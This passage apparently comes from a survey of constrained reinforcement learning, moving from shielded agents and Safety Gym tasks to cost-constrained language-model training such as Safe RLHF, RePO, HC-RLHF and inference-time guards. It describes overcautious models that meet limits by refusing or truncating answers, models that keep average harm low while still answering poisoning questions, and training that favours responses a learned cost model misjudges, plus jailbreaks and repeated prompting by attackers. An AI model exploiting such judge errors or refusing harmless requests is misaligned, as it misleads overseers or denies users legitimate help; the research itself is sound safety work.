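Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version that knows the transition probabilities with ProbShield, which knows them too. The table gives the share of safe episodes, then the return.

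| Task | Required safe share | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 96% | 95.1% / −21.4 | 99.0% / −26.0 |
| BridgeCrossing | 95% | 100% / 1.00 | 97.8% / 0.93 |
| ColourBombV2 | 99% | 99.7% / 26.3 | 98.5% / 19.0 |
| MiniPacman | 99% | 99.7% / 0.995 | 99.3% / 0.966 |

In theory, ProbShield should achieve returns at least as high as RECREG's, because it preserves the best policy under the overall risk limit. RECREG divides that limit into allowances for single steps, which may rule that policy out. But to preserve the policy, ProbShield makes the agent choose from a much more complicated set of actions, and Goodall and Belardinelli attribute its lower returns to the difficulty of learning in that set. On ColourBombV2, RECREG was both safer and higher in return, so ProbShield's lower return there comes from failed optimisation. On MediaStreaming, some of RECREG's advantage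 may come from taking more risk.

Tasks like these make it possible to separate the return lost to the stricter constraint from other losses. When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can compute the best return under the weaker constraint, under the stricter constraint, and under the requirement the method actually enforces. The difference between the first two is the loss from the stricter constraint, the difference between the second and third is the loss from excess caution, and any further gap between the third and the trained policy's return is the loss from failed optimisation. When a task is too large for exact computation, the best return that any method, planner or person achieves while obeying the strict constraint gives a lower bound on S*.

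RECREG also played the Atari game Seaquest, using DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment from images. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Another allowed it to surface only with a diver on board and forbade running out of oxygen or being hit. RECREG earned more reward than the other methods and had few violations. Under the second rule, DreamerV3 without any constraint also had few violations, because good play mostly satisfies the rule. Enforcing such a rule therefore probably reduces reward only slightly. These runs lacked a formal guarantee, since each step had a risk allowance of 1%, which adds up to more than 100% over a long game.

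ASCPO, which keeps the largest cost in an episode within a limit with high probability, does not require known dynamics. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* reports high rewards and fewer violations than existing methods on simulated walking and movement tasks. Because the method uses upper bounds on the mean and variance of the largest cost under the next policy, it can be too cautious and reject a policy that would have met the limit.

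### Hazards and speed limits

Wagner and colleagues estimate that, for learning to progress, a method must tolerate a cost per episode of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on PointPush2, and well below 1 on the circling and speed-limit tasks.

The cost signal is part of the explanation. In a navigation task, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches something, so neither a near miss nor a wide detour incurs any. A runner just below a speed limit also incurs no cost, but it can correct an excess by slowing down. A robot among hazards may have to plan a different route, and the layout changes every episode.

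Safety also conflicts with reward differently in the two kinds of task. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that in navigation, learning to avoid hazards can discourage the robot from doing the task at all. A runner can keep moving forward and earning reward while it learns to stay within the limit. This makes a safe and useful policy easier to find but doesn't guarantee success, since CPO had a negative return on the Swimmer task.

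A constraint that is easy to satisfy can still reduce return substantially. The speed-limit tasks reward speed, so a body that could run at twice the limit might lose about half its unconstrained return by obeying it. Tightening the budget from 15 violating steps to zero should reduce return far less, because 15 steps are only 1.5% of a 1,000-step episode. In the navigation tasks, tightening the budget to zero could reduce return more if some layouts have no practical route around the hazards. The experiments cannot yet show how large that reduction is, because no method was violation-free in more than 88% of episodes on PointGoal2.

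## Expected-cost constraints in training language models

Researchers also use expected-cost constraints to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model answers a prompt one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often improve it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

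A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A thorough answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues therefore had people rank responses separately for each quality, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings.

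People also labelled a response harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories, and the cost model learned to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that people would rank it as more harmful is 88%.

| Term | Delivery robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and road conditions | Prompt and tokens written so far |
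| Action | Push on or brake | Next token |
| Episode | One trip | One response |
| Cost | Damage, 0 or 1 | Cost model's score, positive or negative |
| Budget | Average of 0.01 per trip | Average of zero or less per response |
| Source of variation | Ice | Choice of prompt and random choice of tokens |

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on the cost of every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, they used a Lagrangian method to limit the average cost instead.

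They trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that drew harmful answers from the model, a practice called *red-teaming*, and added these prompts to the training set. On separate test prompts, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. People also found the final model more helpful than the original. The constraint may still have limited the gain in helpfulness, because Alpaca had only learned to imitate example answers and had plenty of room to improve. Measuring any loss would require repeating the training without the constraint.

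### How harmless answers offset harmful ones

The cost model's scores can be negative, so even with a budget of zero, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

Suppose 2% of prompts ask how to poison someone, and the model always gives a usable answer, with a cost of 20. Its answers to all other prompts have a cost of −1 each. The average cost is 0.02 × 20 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.58, which meets a budget of zero. The model could answer every poisoning question and stay within this budget as long as such questions made up no more than about 4.8% of prompts. Scoring each answer as 0 or 1 would prevent harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones, but an average budget of 0.02 would still permit the same behaviour.

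Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for meeting a cost constraint on average while some responses are still harmful. When they applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92, well within the budget of zero, but the same cost model scored 23% of the responses as harmful.

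### Penalising each harmful response

Peng and colleagues' algorithm, RePO, replaces negative costs with zero before averaging. If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, the ordinary average is −2.5, but RePO's is 2.5. RePO's average is zero only if no response is harmful. During training, RePO optimizes harmless responses only for helpfulness and applies a penalty only to harmful ones. The penalty's weight can increase but not decrease.

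The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which is also designed to limit average harm but learns directly from people's rankings. Helpfulness is the change in the reward model's average score. GPT-4, a commercial language model, provided a second judgement of harm.

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Average cost | Harmless (cost model) | Harmless (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
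| Alpaca-7B | None | 0 | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 0 | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

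RePO was safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF, so Safe RLHF must have fallen short of the best model its constraint allowed. RePO also had a lower average cost, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. GPT-4 judged a largely different set of prompts, so its lower figures can't be used to measure how much safety the models lost on new prompts.

RePO caps its penalty weight to keep training manageable, so training can still favour a harmful answer if its reward is high enough, as with the finite penalty in Sauté RL. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing a limit on every response makes training brittle because the worst violation dominates. It keeps the limit on average cost and applies a penalty only when the average exceeds it, so costs of −10 and 5, which average −2.5, incur no penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to prompts with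 images, also limits the average. By contrast, *Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives each training example its own multiplier, though it uses supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

### More confidence in the average

Training estimates the average cost from samples, so a model can exceed its budget without anyone noticing. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to guard against this. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a deliberately strict limit and then runs it on n prompts that it set aside beforehand. With a budget of zero, it releases the model only if

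mean cost + t · (standard deviation) / √n ≤ 0

where t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large n. Otherwise it returns no model. If the costs satisfy the test's statistical assumptions, the chance of releasing a model whose true average is over budget is at most 10%.

The model that answers every poisoning question would easily pass this test. Its costs have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so with 4,000 test prompts the left side is about −0.52. HC-RLHF gives more certainty about the average cost, but it doesn't limit what the model does on any one kind of prompt.

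In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose expected cost exceeded the limit. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, the maximum the guarantee allows. The extra caution did not visibly reduce helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

### Limiting the worst responses

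Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the responses of a reference model and of the new model by cost, then compares the two at each rank. It requires

∫ w(u) · max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ

where Q(u) is the u-quantile of cost, w(u) is the weight on that rank, and κ is the required improvement.

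With equal weights, this is weaker than requiring the average to improve by κ, because it ignores ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 0, while the new model's responses cost −11 in 95% of cases and 50 in the other 5%. The integral is 10.45, which satisfies the constraint for κ = 10 even though the average improves by only 7.95. If only the worst 10% of responses count, the integral drops to 5.5 and the new model no longer satisfies the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues report that such deteriorations usually shrink towards zero by the end of training, but the constraint does not require this.

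In experiments, the cost model scored 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as harmless, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for the RAD version that counts only the tail. The tail-only version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, but three other RAD weightings were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and scored about 96% harmless.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training. Another language model judged which of two responses was less harmful. Safe RLHF beat the starting model on 68% of prompts and lost on 12%, so the benefit of an average limit carried over to unfamiliar prompts. The tail version of RAD beat Safe RLHF on 29% and lost on 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. These comparisons do not measure how often any of the models gave a harmful answer.

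Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, found a much larger loss of performance in a different setting. They used supervised learning to teach new tasks to safety-trained models, with data in which half the examples were harmful. Their constraint allows at most 5% of a fixed set of safe example answers to become noticeably less likely than under the starting model. To make this constraint trainable, they replace the count of violations with a smooth upper bound. With their main settings, the bound limits the average deterioration, counting improvements as zero, much as RePO does with cost.

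For Qwen-3.5-4B, ordinary training on school mathematics raised the share of harmful answers from 35% to 64%. The constraint kept that share at 36%, but accuracy on mathematics was 27%, compared with 63% without it. On a simpler task, judging whether a film review is positive, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The constraint also preserves whatever faults the starting model has. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 79% of harmful test prompts before the new training, and between 78% and 79% afterwards.

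### Enforcing a budget while the model writes

A separate program can also enforce a limit while the model writes, without retraining the model. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this with InferenceGuard, which tracks the remaining budget as Sauté RL does. InferenceGuard samples several continuations of a response, discards those it predicts will exceed the budget, and extends the most helpful of the rest.

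Ji and colleagues prove that if some policy can stay within budget with probability one, the best policy in their modified problem also does. InferenceGuard searches only a limited number of continuations, so this guarantee does not apply to it. It kept 91% of responses within budget with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, a model that Safe RLHF had already trained. With Beaver, it also had the highest reward of the methods tested, so the stricter limit did not reduce measured helpfulness for that model.

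A language model has an advantage over many robots because it can usually refuse, much as the delivery robot can brake on ice. The main drawback of a strict limit is then that the model withholds or shortens answers that would have been harmless. One method in Ji and colleagues' comparison kept its model within the limit mainly by making answers very short, which earned poor rewards. Refusing can also do harm, for example when someone needs urgent medical advice.

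*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the ordinary limit on average cost at inference time. The method, LARA, uses a set of calibration prompts to find the multiplier λ that brings the average cost to the budget. In its simplest form, it then samples several complete responses to each new prompt and chooses the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the multiplier may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

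### A learned judge and hostile users

In Safety Gym, the simulator detects when a robot enters a hazard. In Safe RLHF and its successors, even the training costs come from a learned model, so a response that the model wrongly scores as harmless incurs no penalty. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model agreed with people's labels in 86% of cases, and people agreed with one another on safety only about two thirds of the time.

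An error rate of 14% makes rare harm hard to measure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the cost model is wrong equally often about harmful and harmless ones. It would flag about 17 harmful responses and 137 harmless ones. Training the language model can make this worse by favouring responses whose cost the cost model underestimates, as happens with cost critics. More training against the same cost model cannot correct these errors. Dai and colleagues collected new labels in each round, which can correct errors that people notice.

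HC-RLHF's guarantee also assumes that users send the same mixture of prompts as in the safety test, but that mixture can change. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that rare harmful prompts may become common and that users may reword requests to avoid detection. If poisoning questions rose from 2% to 10% of prompts, the average cost in the earlier example would rise from −0.58 to 1.1 with no change to the model.

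An attacker can send only prompts that elicit harmful answers. A low average cost over other users' prompts does not limit the harm to that attacker's victims. Red-teaming helps against attacks that testers find, but Ji and colleagues leave *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, to future work. Attackers can also repeat a prompt until the model gives a rare harmful answer.
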